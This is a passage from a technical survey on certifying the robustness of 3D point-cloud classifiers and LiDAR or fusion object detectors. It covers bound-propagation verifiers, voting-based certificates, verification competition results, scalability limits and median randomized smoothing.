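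Shifts are a harder test than rotation because every point can move independently. Lorenz and colleagues scaled each object to fit in a sphere of radius 1 and let every coordinate change by up to 0.01. With 256 points and ordinary training, they certified no objects. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples, raised the certification rate to 3.2%. Training with interval bounds raised it to 84.7%, although accuracy on unchanged objects fell from 86.1% to 79.1%. The choice of training made far more difference here than the better bound on the maximum did in the rotation tests, where it added at most 15.6 percentage points.

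The same training also worked with 2,048 points, and 3DCertify certified 94.9% of the objects that the network classified correctly. The network's accuracy was 77.4%, so the certified objects were roughly 73% of the total.

3DCertify can't verify the complete PointNet, which also contains alignment networks. Each computes a matrix from the cloud, and PointNet multiplies every point's coordinates or features by it to bring the object into a standard position. An attacker who moves the points changes both the matrix and the numbers it multiplies. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) designed 3DVerifier to handle this multiplication.

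The product of two uncertain numbers isn't linear, but it has simple linear bounds. If *a* is at least *l*ₐ and *b* is at least *l*_b, then (*a* − *l*ₐ)(*b* − *l*_b) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives

*ab* ≥ *l*_b*a* + *l*ₐ*b* − *l*ₐ*l*_b

If *b* is at most *u*_b, then (*a* − *l*_a)(*u*_b − *b*) also can't be negative, which gives an upper bound on *ab*. Neither bound differs from *ab* by more than the width of *a*'s range times the width of *b*'s range, so both are tight when the input changes little.

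The two factors reach the multiplication along different paths through the network, and tracing both paths back to the input for every later layer would be slow. 3DVerifier instead works forwards once to express the product's bounds in terms of the original coordinates. When it later works backwards from the output, it can go straight from the multiplication to the input.

Mu and colleagues searched for the largest shift they could certify for each object. For a nine-layer PointNet that read 64 points and had no alignment networks, the average certified shift was 0.0051, compared with 0.0036 for 3DCertify. Each search step took 8 seconds, compared with 51 for 3DCertify. For a nine-layer PointNet that read 1,024 points and had alignment networks, the average was 0.374, and each step took 128 seconds.

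There are two reasons to doubt these results. First, the paper uses whichever input has the highest possible value as the upper bound on a maximum. In the earlier example this gives *y* ≤ *x*₂, which is false when *x*₁ = 0.25 and *x*₂ = 0. If the program uses the bound as printed, its certificates can be wrong, and the comparison with 3DCertify is unfair. Second, an average certified shift of 0.374 is surprisingly large if the objects have a radius of 1, as is usual for ModelNet40.

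One row of the results appears inconsistent. For a network with alignment that reads 64 points, the smallest certified shift for any object is 0.021, but the smallest successful attack is 0.01. A sound verifier could not produce these figures on the same objects. That network uses averages instead of maxima, so the bound on the maximum may not be the only problem.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced 3DCertify's convex hull with a direct formula, in a verifier called MaxLin. Let *x*ᵢ be the input with the highest upper limit, *u*ᵢ, and let *u*ⱼ be the second-highest upper limit. If *x*ᵢ is certain to be the largest input, the maximum is simply *x*ᵢ. Otherwise MaxLin uses

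*y* ≤ *u*ⱼ + (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)(*x*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ) / (*u*ᵢ − *l*ᵢ)

where *l*ᵢ is the lower limit of *x*ᵢ. In the example, this gives 0.25 + 0.75*x*₂, the same line that 3DCertify finds with much more work.

Xiao and colleagues compared the two verifiers on ordinary PointNets, letting every coordinate change by up to 0.005. For a car 4.0 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, scaled in the same way, this would be a shift of about 1.2 cm.

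| Points | 3DCertify: certified | 3DCertify: time | MaxLin: certified | MaxLin: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 74.0% | 18 s | 74.0% | 11 s |
| 64 | 40.7% | 96 s | 47.7% | 37 s |
| 128 | 11.4% | 207 s | 14.8% | 86 s |
| 256 | 4.5% | 495 s | 4.5% | 200 s |

MaxLin's bound on the maximum is therefore better than 3DCertify's, and the 3DCertify columns are now mainly of historical interest. But neither verifier can prove much about an ordinarily trained network that takes 256 points as input.

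### Counting votes

If an attacker can put a point anywhere, bounds on its coordinates are of little use because they must cover the whole space. Voting methods avoid this problem by limiting how many votes each point can affect.

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies many random samples of an object's points and outputs the most common label. An attacker who changes only a few points can't affect the samples that contain none of them.

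Suppose a method classifies every possible pair of points from a 10-point object and outputs the most common label. It labels 33 of the 45 pairs "car" and 12 "tree". If an attacker moves one point, only the 9 pairs that contain it can change. At worst, all 9 switch from "car" to "tree", and "car" still wins 24 to 21. If the attacker moves two points, 17 pairs contain at least one of them. At worst, "car" then loses 16 to 29, so the method can't certify the label.

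Removing or adding a point does less damage than moving one, because a move can switch each affected pair's vote from "car" to "tree". If the attacker removes a point, its 9 pairs disappear, leaving "car" with at least 24 votes and "tree" with at most 12. If the attacker adds a point, 10 new pairs appear, and the worst result is 33 to 22.

In general, suppose the cloud has *n* points, each sample contains *k* of them, and the attacker changes *r* points. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* points from *n*. The share of samples that contain at least one changed point is

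1 − C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and the winning label is safe if its lead, as a share of all votes, is more than twice this. For 2,048 points, samples of 16 and 30 changed points, the formula gives 21%, so the label needs a lead of more than 42 percentage points.

A cloud of this size has about 4 × 10³⁹ possible samples of 16 points, so Liu and colleagues draw 10,000 at random and use them to estimate limits on the true vote shares. The certificate is therefore probabilistic, with at most a 0.01% chance of error for each object. On ModelNet40, they certified the correct label for 69.7% of test objects when an attacker could move any 30 of the 2,048 points anywhere. An actual attack of this size reduced an ordinary PointNet's accuracy to 0%.

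Gaussian smoothing, which adds random noise to the coordinates, also certified 0% in this test, but the test is a poor fit for the method. Its guarantee holds only up to a limit on the total distance that the points move. To cover 30 points that can each cross the whole object, it would have to certify an ℓ2 distance of about 19 on objects with a radius of about 1.

Smaller samples are less likely to contain a changed point, but they are harder to classify correctly. Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on small samples, which greatly improved certified accuracy.

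*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removes the randomness. It divides the cloud into separate groups and classifies each group once. It assigns each point to a group by applying a hash function, a fixed calculation whose output looks random, to the point's coordinates. A point's group depends only on its own coordinates, so when an attacker adds a point, all the others stay in their groups.

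Adding or removing a point affects one group, while moving a point can affect two, the one it leaves and the one it enters. Suppose 80 of 100 groups vote "car" and 15 vote "tree". Each affected group can reduce the 65-vote lead by up to 2, so an attacker would have to add or remove at least 33 points to change the result. The certificate therefore covers up to 32 added or removed points, or up to 16 changes if the attacker can also move points.

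These certificates have no error probability and need only one run of the network per group. On ModelNet40, Zhang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 79% when the attacker can add, remove or move up to 50 points in any combination. In their comparison, PointGuard's certified accuracy at this level was 0%.

Neither voting method depends on the network's internals, so both work with any classifier, however large. Both papers also prove that no better guarantee is possible without assumptions about the classifier. However, the certificate covers only the result of the vote, so the original network may still be easy to fool when it reads the whole cloud.

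### Changes that move every point

A limit on the number of changed points doesn't help against rotation, which moves nearly all of them. TPC, which Chu, Li and Li introduced in 2022, randomizes the transformation instead. To certify a classifier against rotation about the vertical axis, it turns the object by many random angles, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If an attacker has already turned the object by 5°, every copy is turned 5° further than it would have been. When the random angles vary by much more than 5°, the copies made with and without the attack cover nearly the same range of angles, so the vote can't change much.

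This works because two turns about the same axis combine into a single turn. Shearing, which slides the upper part of an object sideways, combines in the same way. Tapering, which narrows the object towards one end, is harder because two tapers don't combine into another taper of the same form. Like the other voting methods, TPC can be used with networks other than PointNet, but its guarantees have an error probability.

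Small independent shifts also move every point. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, November 2025) introduced FreqCert, which tries to certify robustness to these shifts with another vote. It links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and analyses the resulting graph in terms of patterns that vary slowly or quickly over the object, much as sound can be broken into low and high notes. It then finds the pattern to which each point contributes most strongly and uses this to draw 32 overlapping samples of 128 points, each centred on a different band of patterns. Finally, it classifies each sample and takes a vote.

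On ModelNet40, with 1,024 points per object, Zhou and colleagues report that FreqCert has some certified accuracy up to a total ℓ2 shift of 0.12, while Gaussian smoothing certifies nothing beyond 0.02. If an attacker spreads a total shift of 0.12 evenly, each point moves by less than 0.004. Under an actual attack with a total shift of 1.0, FreqCert's accuracy was still above 70%.

Zhou and colleagues also tested FreqCert on ScanObjectNN, a set of 2,902 scans of real objects in 15 categories. They report the results only as curves, which show FreqCert again doing better than smoothing but losing accuracy faster than on ModelNet40. The paper describes the test scans as including background clutter in one place and as containing only the objects in another, so it is unclear how realistic the test was.

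The more serious problem is the proof, which goes from the claim that a small shift does not change which band each point belongs to, to the conclusion that each sample keeps its label. But the points inside the samples have still moved, and the proof does not limit how much that can change the classifier's output. The same formula would wrongly certify a classifier that changes its answer whenever any point moves.

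The argument about the bands also relies on 2*x* + *x*² being less than *x*/2 for small positive *x*, which is never true. FreqCert may well resist attacks better than an ordinary classifier, but its published certified accuracies are not guarantees.

### From one object to a driving scene

Lorenz and colleagues put a LiDAR scan at around 100,000 points, about 50 times as many as in the largest cloud they verified. 3DCertify can bound the positions of 300,000 rotating points in a tenth of a second, but that time doesn't include verifying the network itself. PointPillars should be easier to verify than PointNet in one respect, because each max-pooling operation covers at most 100 points. But a scan fills thousands of pillars, and a point near the edge of one pillar can move into the next.

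Voting has a different problem with full scans. Suppose a distant car has only 20 points in a scan of 100,000. A random sample of 16 points will almost certainly contain none of them. To keep 10 of the car's points on average, each sample must contain half the scan. But then each point is in half the samples, so an attacker who moves one point can switch half the votes, and even a unanimous vote would not be safe. Dividing the scan into groups, as PointCert does, has the same problem, because with 100 groups, most would contain no points from the car.

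Using only the points near the car would help, but this assumes that the car has already been located. The classifiers in these studies don't have to find the object, since ModelNet40 clouds contain no road, walls or other vehicles. Lorenz and colleagues also centre and scale each object before the network processes it. This removes changes in position and size, so they don't test them, but a detector has to estimate both position and size.

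If the program centres and scales the cloud after an attack, one added point far from the object changes the coordinates of every other point. A certificate for one added point in the centred and scaled cloud doesn't cover those changes.

When an object turns, its class stays the same, but its box has to turn with it. The closest 3DCertify comes to such detailed output is part segmentation, where the network labels each point as, for example, part of a wing or a chair leg. With 64 points per object, Lorenz and colleagues certified the labels of about 96% of the correctly labelled points for turns of up to 10° either way. Unlike the correct box, the correct label for each point stays the same when the object turns.

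Finally, a simple vote doesn't work for boxes. Many samples may agree on "car", but they will rarely produce exactly the same box, and some may produce none. A method could take the median of each coordinate instead. If an attacker can change 10 of 101 values, the new median must lie between the 41st and 61st of the original values in sorted order. This extends the counting argument to boxes, but the guarantee is useful only if those two values are close together, because the usual IoU thresholds allow only small errors.

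## How large a detector can be verified without sampling?

An annual competition provides the best measure because its organisers run every verifier on the same networks, with the same time limits and on rented computers of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tool proved 66 of 72 properties of a small YOLO detector. The same tool verified an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about twelve times as many as the largest detector in the IoUCert study.

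The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a detector is to verify. Difficulty depends more on how many input values can change, how much they can change, and how many neurons this leaves uncertain, meaning that the input to their ReLU could be positive or negative.

### The competition's YOLO detector

The detector is the reduced YOLOv2 that Brückner and colleagues also tested. It takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels (8,112 values) and divides it into 13 by 13 cells. For each cell it outputs five candidate boxes, each described by 25 numbers, for a total of 845 boxes.

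A property requires only that at least one of these boxes, before NMS, still predicts the object with enough confidence, and the benchmark's description includes no minimum IoU. In 2026 the verifiers had six hours for all 72 properties, an average of 300 seconds each. The 2025 rules set the same total time limit. The table shows how many properties each tool proved. The 2025 figures are from Kaulen and colleagues.

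| Tool | Proved in 2025 | Proved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 61 | 66 |
| NeuralSAT | 52 | 64 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 64 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 50 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | 8 |
| NNV | 71 | not listed |

No tool found a counterexample in either year, so the properties left unproved are unsettled. The scores don't separate timeouts from crashes and "unknown" answers. In 2026 α,β-CROWN usually needed about two seconds for a proof, and it took less than seven seconds for each of the two properties that no other tool proved. The six it failed to prove are probably much harder, so a slightly longer time limit might not help.

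NNV's 71 results in 2025 are probably not all proofs, because the tool includes a sampling method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a benchmark of small photographs that year, NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19. Kaulen and colleagues also counted 19 incorrect results for NNV when they allowed a small numerical tolerance in checking counterexamples. In 2026 NNV's developers entered it for the whole main track, but it is missing from the YOLO results. Ladner and colleagues omit tools that time out on every property.

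SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that computes CROWN bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It completed only eight proofs, which suggests that such bounds can do little alone, but it also ran without a graphics processor, so slow hardware may partly explain the low number. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second overall.

### Parameters and inputs

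The next table shows α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on some of the competition's other networks.

| Network | Parameters | Input values that can change | Proved | Counter-examples | Unsettled | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 1 pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 s |
| ResNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 | 100 s |
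| Two ResNets, 100 classes | 2.5 and 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 | 100 s |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 and 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 100 s |
| YOLO variant (CCTSDB) | 100,000 | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 | 350 s |

The largest network is the only one in the table with a proof for every property. Most proofs took less than half a minute, but three took more than 17 minutes each, presumably because more of the image could change. The smallest networks, the transformers, have the most unsettled properties. The comparison is a little unfair to the ResNets and transformers, because their benchmarks exclude the properties that basic CROWN bounds could prove.

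Verifiable changes can also be physically tiny. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether an image classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 properties, 93 of them with proofs, but the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns by angles such as 0.00025°. The benchmark also gives each pixel its own range of values, so the verifier has to cover many images that no camera position could produce.

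A LiDAR detector processes far more values than the YOLO benchmark and produces far more candidate boxes. Lorenz and colleagues estimate 100,000 points per scan, which gives 300,000 coordinates, 37 times the number of values in the benchmark's image. With Lang and colleagues' settings, PointPillars' backbone receives a view from above with 220,000 squares and 64 channels, or about 14 million values. The detection head then produces about 110,000 candidate boxes, compared with 845 for the benchmark.

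### Why there is no fast method for every network

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete because a ReLU network can represent a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Each variable in the puzzle is true or false, and each clause is a condition such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". The problem is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies every clause.

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause above fails only if *a* = 0, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1. The neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in all others. With one such neuron per clause, the network can compute

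*y*₁ = 1 − (number of failed clauses)

which reaches 1 only if the puzzle has a solution. The verifier also has to exclude fractions such as *a* = 0.5. Two more neurons per variable are enough for this, because

ReLU(*a*) − 2 ReLU(*a* − 0.5)

is 0 at *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 and positive everywhere in between. A second output, *y*₂, adds up these terms for all the variables. An input with *y*₁ = 1 and *y*₂ = 0 is then a solution to the puzzle, and a proof that no such input exists shows that the puzzle has none. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a method that can.

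The competition includes 100 puzzles in this form, with up to 100 variables. Trying every combination of 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ attempts, yet four tools solved all the puzzles within about 100 seconds each. The worst case means that no known method is fast for every network, but it doesn't show that any particular detector is too hard to verify.

### Why depth is expensive

IBP's bounds can loosen exponentially with depth even without ReLUs. Suppose two values each lie between −1 and 1, and each layer rotates the pair by 45°. The possible pairs form a square, and after 20 layers they fill the same square. IBP keeps a separate range for each value, and each rotation multiplies the width of those ranges by √2, so after 20 layers they are 1,024 times too wide.

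CROWN avoids this loss because it handles linear layers exactly. It still adds some error at every uncertain ReLU, and later layers can magnify that error.

CROWN needs a tight input range for every ReLU to keep the error small. Luna, the program LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, gets these ranges by starting a separate backward pass at each layer that needs a range. The pass for the tenth layer goes back through ten layers, and the pass for the twentieth through twenty, so doubling the depth roughly quadruples the work. Luna can also use IBP ranges for the intermediate layers, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

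Memory is also a problem. Each backward pass keeps a table of coefficients with a row for every neuron it bounds. If a layer had a million uncertain neurons and every coordinate of a 100,000-point scan could change, the full table would have 300 billion entries and take up 1.2 terabytes at four bytes each. The graphics processor that most competitors chose has 24 gigabytes. A real verifier could store less, because each value in an image layer depends on only part of the scan, and Luna skips neurons whose sign is certain. But both help less as the perturbation grows and the network gets deeper.

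### When a point crosses a border

PointPillars sorts points into squares 16 cm wide. This step is discontinuous because a small movement can put a point in a different square. If a point is 15 cm from the left edge of its square and an attacker can move it up to 2 cm to either side, its position can range from 13 to 17 cm from that edge, which extends into the next square.

While the point stays in its own square, whose centre is at 8 cm, its offset from the centre is between 5 and 8 cm. Once it crosses the border, the nearest centre is at 24 cm and the offset is between −8 and −7 cm. A verifier that keeps one range for the offset has to use −8 to 8 cm, the full width of a square, although the point can move only 2 cm. Crossing the border also moves the point from the first pillar to the second, which changes the averages and maxima in both.

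The verifier could treat the two squares as separate cases, which works well for one point. But if points are spread evenly within their squares and each can move up to 2 cm along both ground axes, about 44% of them can cross a border. On a car with 200 points, about 87 can cross, which gives at least 10²⁶ combinations. If each point can move by only 1 mm, about five can cross, and 32 combinations may be enough.

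A verifier can also bound each pillar without splitting. For each feature, it bounds the maximum from below using the points that are certain to be in the pillar, and from above using all the points that might be in it. This is sound if the bounds for each point also allow for changes in the pillar's average. The method works poorly for distant cars, where a pillar may hold only one or two points and could end up empty.

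Some changes avoid the problem. PointPillars doesn't divide space vertically, so a point that moves straight up or down stays in its pillar. A change in reflectance doesn't move the point. Certificates for these changes would be much easier to obtain, but they would not cover an attacker who can move points sideways.

### Sparse convolution and attention

Most of the space around a vehicle is empty, so many voxel detectors use sparse convolution, which computes only at occupied cells. While the set of occupied cells stays the same, the convolution is linear and bound propagation handles it exactly, but if a point can enter an empty cell, the output can change abruptly.

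In one common version, a layer produces an output only at cells that were already occupied. Suppose all the layer's weights are 1 and an empty cell has neighbours whose features add up to 3. The cell's output is 0, but it becomes 3.01 if a point with a feature of 0.01 enters the cell. A verifier has to consider both cases or use a range that covers them. The newly occupied cell can also affect its neighbours in the next layer.

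*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV and lists 3D convolution and several kinds of graph layer as supported, but not sparse convolution. A graph could represent the occupied cells as nodes, and NNV3 can handle uncertainty in the nodes' features, but the paper doesn't describe a way to handle uncertainty about which nodes exist. One of its tests uses a model of a 24-node power grid, whereas a single scan fills thousands of pillars.

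Attention layers are hard to verify for a different reason. They compare parts of the input with one another and use the results to weight a sum. Both the weights and the values they multiply depend on the input, so the verifier must bound products of uncertain numbers, as it must for PointNet's alignment networks. It must also bound the exponential functions that produce the weights.

The competition's two vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their designers also replaced the normalisation with a kind that is easier to verify. For pixel changes of 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026. The finer of the two networks divides its image into 16 patches, so each attention step makes 256 comparisons. If 7,000 pillars all attended to one another, each step would make 49 million.

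Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties in 2026, at about one second each. This result needs checking because ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks and proved only 35 properties of the ResNets with 100 classes, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The transformer benchmark's creators also warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because they removed images for which an attack succeeded.

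### What NMS adds

The YOLO benchmark leaves out NMS, which makes its property easier to prove but less useful. Suppose box A lies on one parked car, box C lies on the next, and box B overlaps both boxes by more than the NMS threshold. The scores are 0.80 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.60 for C. NMS keeps A, deletes B because it overlaps A, and then keeps C. If a small change raises B's score to 0.81, NMS keeps B and deletes both A and C, even though C's score has not changed.

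A verifier can prove that C survives by checking that every box that might outscore C overlaps it too little to delete it. This check is sound but incomplete. It fails even with the original scores, because B outscores C and overlaps it enough to delete it. C still survives, because A deletes B first. A more precise check would have to follow the order of the deletions, which can change with the input.

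The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of boxes. The YOLO benchmark's 845 boxes form about 357,000 pairs, and PointPillars' 110,000 boxes form about six billion. The verifier can ignore boxes whose scores are certain to stay below the confidence threshold, but it needs tight score bounds to identify them.

### Making the network easier to verify

Certified training, which penalises loose bounds while the network learns, has the best measurements of any remedy. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows the results for four of them, which sort small photographs into ten classes.

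| Pixel change | Network | Accuracy | Provably correct | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training for the larger change reduced accuracy by about 26 percentage points. A drop that large would make most detectors useless. The drop could be smaller for a LiDAR network, since interval training lowered the accuracy of Lorenz and colleagues' PointNet by only seven points.

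At 2/255, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one, but the timeouts could explain the difference. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Across all six networks, 2,994 checks timed out, using 35 days of computing time in total.

Pruning removes weights or neurons from a trained network. Removing an uncertain neuron halves the worst-case number of cases. Removing neurons whose sign is already certain would help far less. Conversely, the competition's ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks to have more uncertain neurons but the same outputs, which makes them harder to verify. Pruning usually changes the outputs, so engineers would have to measure the detector's accuracy again, and the certificate would apply only to the pruned version.

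A smaller backbone has the same drawback. Ladner and colleagues give no accuracy for the reduced YOLOv2, so it is unclear how much performance its designers gave up.

Another approach reduces the number of inputs. In one benchmark, a first network generates camera images of a vehicle ahead, and a second estimates the distance to it. The combined network has only five inputs: the intended distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12, although the largest combined network has 68 million parameters. But a proof covers only images that the first network can generate, and a real camera may record others.

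Verifying only the detection head would avoid analyzing the pillars, sparse convolution and backbone, but the certificate would cover changes to the backbone's output, not to the scan. Suppose the head is provably safe when each feature changes by at most 0.1. If moving some points by 2 cm can change a feature by 0.5, the certificate doesn't apply. Running the backbone on many altered scans gives only a lower bound on how much features can change. Proving that they never change by more than 0.1 requires an upper bound for the backbone, which is the hardest part of the proof.

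### Proofs and rounding

Rounding can invalidate a proof in two places. The first is the verifier. LeCates and Wu note that Luna, like other leading tools, computes its bounds in floating-point arithmetic, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error. If a verifier reports that a score stays at least 0.000001 above the threshold, but its rounding error could be as large as 0.00001, the score could still fall below the threshold.

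A verifier can keep floating-point rounding errors from invalidating its bounds by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. Their 2026 YOLO experiments used a machine with a GPU, so those results may not have this protection.

Rounding also occurs in the detector itself, when it runs on the vehicle's computer. Szász and colleagues exploited this rounding, and it has already affected the competition, where in 2025 Kaulen and colleagues saw counterexamples that violated a property on some hardware but not on other hardware.

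The 2026 organisers therefore recalculated every counterexample with one fixed version of the software, on an ordinary processor. If the output broke the property exactly, the counterexample overruled any claim of proof. If the output fell short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample got full points, but tools that claimed a proof received no penalty. Two contradictory answers could therefore both count as correct. This is reasonable for a competition, but for a vehicle, engineers would want a proof with a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

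Vehicles may also run compressed networks whose weights have been rounded to a few bits. NNV3 can treat this rounding as a range for each weight. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, Tumlin and colleagues let every weight in one layer change by an amount equivalent to 8-bit rounding, and proved that 69 of 100 images kept their label, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The proofs do not cover rounding during the calculation itself, and changing several layers at once makes the problem much slower to solve.

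### LiDAR and fusion detectors

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe takes a LiDAR scan as input. MetaRoom's images come from a dense point cloud, but its networks classify the images and don't take the points as input. IoUCert and the runway studies verify camera-based detectors, and the PointNet verifiers handle networks that take points as input but don't output boxes. None of this work provides a deterministic proof for a detector that turns a LiDAR scan into a list of 3D boxes, or for a fusion detector.

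The most feasible first proof of this kind would cover a small PointPillars model without attention, and only changes that keep every point in its pillar, such as changes in reflectance or height. A fusion detector would be harder to verify, because the proof would also have to cover the camera's pixels and the step that matches them to LiDAR points.

For networks too large to analyze exactly, NNV3 has a second mode that runs the network on sampled inputs. Verification time then depends on how long the network takes to run, not on how many of its neurons are uncertain, but the guarantee is only probabilistic.

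## How does random noise give a guarantee for a full-size 3D detector?

Testing a large detector on sampled inputs is easy, but good results prove nothing about the inputs in between. Randomized smoothing gets a guarantee by changing the detector. For every input, the vehicle's computer makes many copies, adds different random noise to each, runs the detector on all of them and outputs a summary such as the median. If an attacker changes the input slightly, most of the resulting noisy copies are nearly as likely to come from the original input. The median therefore can't move far, and a short formula gives the limit.

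The method uses only the detector's outputs, so it avoids most of the obstacles to bound propagation. It still applies when a point crosses a pillar border or NMS switches from one box to another, and the network can have any number of layers. Huang and colleagues used it to certify the full-size fusion detectors CLOCs, FocalsConv and MVX-Net.

### Why the median is stable

Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) explain in *Detection as Regression* why averaging works badly for box coordinates. The standard bound on an average depends on the whole range of values the output could take. Suppose a detector can report distances from 0 to 70.4 m, and its average over noisy copies of the input is 35.2 m. If an attacker can shift the input by one standard deviation of the noise, the bound only places the new average between 11.2 and 59.2 m. That interval would be just as wide if the distances reported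 for the noisy copies had all been within a centimetre of each other.

The median has a much better bound. Suppose 15.9% of the noisy copies give a car a confidence below 0.8, and the attacker shifts the input by one standard deviation of the noise. The worst case is when all the low-scoring copies lie beyond a flat boundary one standard deviation from the original input in the direction of the shift, because the regions furthest in that direction gain the most copies. The shift moves the centre of the noise onto this boundary, so half the copies now score below 0.8 and the median is 0.8. So if at most 15.9% of the copies score below 0.8 before the attack, a shift of this size can't push the median below 0.8.

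To state this in general, write Φ(*t*) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point *t* standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse calculation. Let *e* be the ℓ2 size of the input change divided by the noise's standard deviation σ. After the change, the *q*-th percentile of the outputs lies between these two percentiles of the outputs before it:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) − *e*) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*) + *e*)

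For the median, Φ⁻¹(*q*) is 0, so the bounds are the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles when *e* = 0.5, the 15.9th and 84.1st when *e* = 1, and the 2.3rd and 97.7th when *e* = 2. A few extreme outputs beyond these percentiles do not change the bounds.

Averages are not hopeless if more is known about the outputs. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* bounds the shift in the average using the outputs' standard deviation *s* instead of their range:

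shift ≤ *s* √(exp(*e*²) − 1)

This gives a bound on the average of 1.31*s* for *e* = 1 and 7.3*s* for *e* = 2. If the outputs follow a normal distribution, the median's bounds are *s* and 2*s*, which are tighter, especially for large changes. Measuring how steeply the average changes with the input tightens the bound on the average. The paper tests this on a network that estimates the rotation of handwritten digits, and nobody seems to have tried it on a detector.

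### From one number to a list of boxes

The true percentiles are unknown, so Chiang and colleagues estimate them by ranking the outputs. Their main test uses σ = 0.25 and changes of up to 0.36, so *e* = 1.44 and the lower bound on the median is the 7.5th percentile. About 150 of the outputs from 2,000 noisy copies should fall below it, but the number varies by chance, so the program has to use roughly the 100th lowest output to be 99.999% sure of a valid bound.

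A detector also outputs a list whose length and order can change from copy to copy. If it lists a dog and then a car for one copy but only the car for another, taking the median of the first box would mix up the two objects. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by label and by position in the image, and sort each group by location. If a copy has fewer boxes than the others, they fill the missing entries with infinite values.

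They then certify each coordinate separately and compute the IoU of the 16 most extreme boxes, a check that Cohen and colleagues later used for runways. They treat the label as one more number and certify it only if its lower and upper bounds are equal.

Taking the median of each coordinate separately can produce a box that the detector did not predict for any noisy copy. If the detector places a car at (10, 0), (11, 2) and (12, 1) in three copies, the medians give (11, 1). This is harmless when the boxes are close together, but it could put a box in the gap between two parked cars if the detector picks one car in some copies and the other car in the rest.

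On 5,000 everyday photographs, *Detection as Regression* reports an average precision of 48.7% for the image detector YOLOv3, 32.0% for its smoothed version, and a certified average precision of 4.2% at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The smoothed version used a second network to remove most of the noise before detection. Without that network, its average precision fell to 9.5% and the certified figure to 0.4%.

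The certified precision also accounts for false objects, which most certificates for detectors ignore. It is the number of certified boxes divided by the largest number of boxes that could appear under attack. On 500 of the photographs, with a confidence threshold of 0.8, the smoothed detector's precision was 89% without an attack, but its certified precision was 29%. The share of objects found fell less, from 16% to a certified 9%.

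An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects it found by only 1.1%. The authors conclude that their bound is probably loose, although the attack may have been weak, because it used only five noisy copies to choose each step.

### A grid over angles and distances

Huang and colleagues' method, COMMIT, applies median smoothing to the detection of a car ahead that is turned by up to 30° either way or stands 10 to 15 m away. A 30° turn changes far more pixels than a single smoothing certificate can cover. TPC avoids this problem for point-cloud classifiers by randomizing the angle, but that requires a formula for the effect of a turn. No such formula exists for the camera image of a car, because turning the car brings some parts into view and hides others.

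COMMIT therefore divides the range into small intervals, either 600 of 0.1° for rotation or 500 of 1 cm for distance. The driving simulator CARLA produces the image and point cloud for each grid position. COMMIT certifies one interval at a time, and if every interval passes, the certificate covers the whole range.

Pixels and point coordinates have different units, so COMMIT allows a different noise level for each, σₓ for the image and σₚ for the points. Let *M*ₓ be the largest ℓ2 distance between the image at a grid position and any other image in the interval, and let *M*ₚ be the same for the point cloud. The combined size of the change is

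*e* = √(*M*ₓ²/σₓ² + *M*ₚ²/σₚ²)

Dividing each pixel value by σₓ and each point coordinate by σₚ gives the noise a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the bound for ordinary smoothing applies. The sizes of the rescaled pixel and point changes combine by Pythagoras' theorem.

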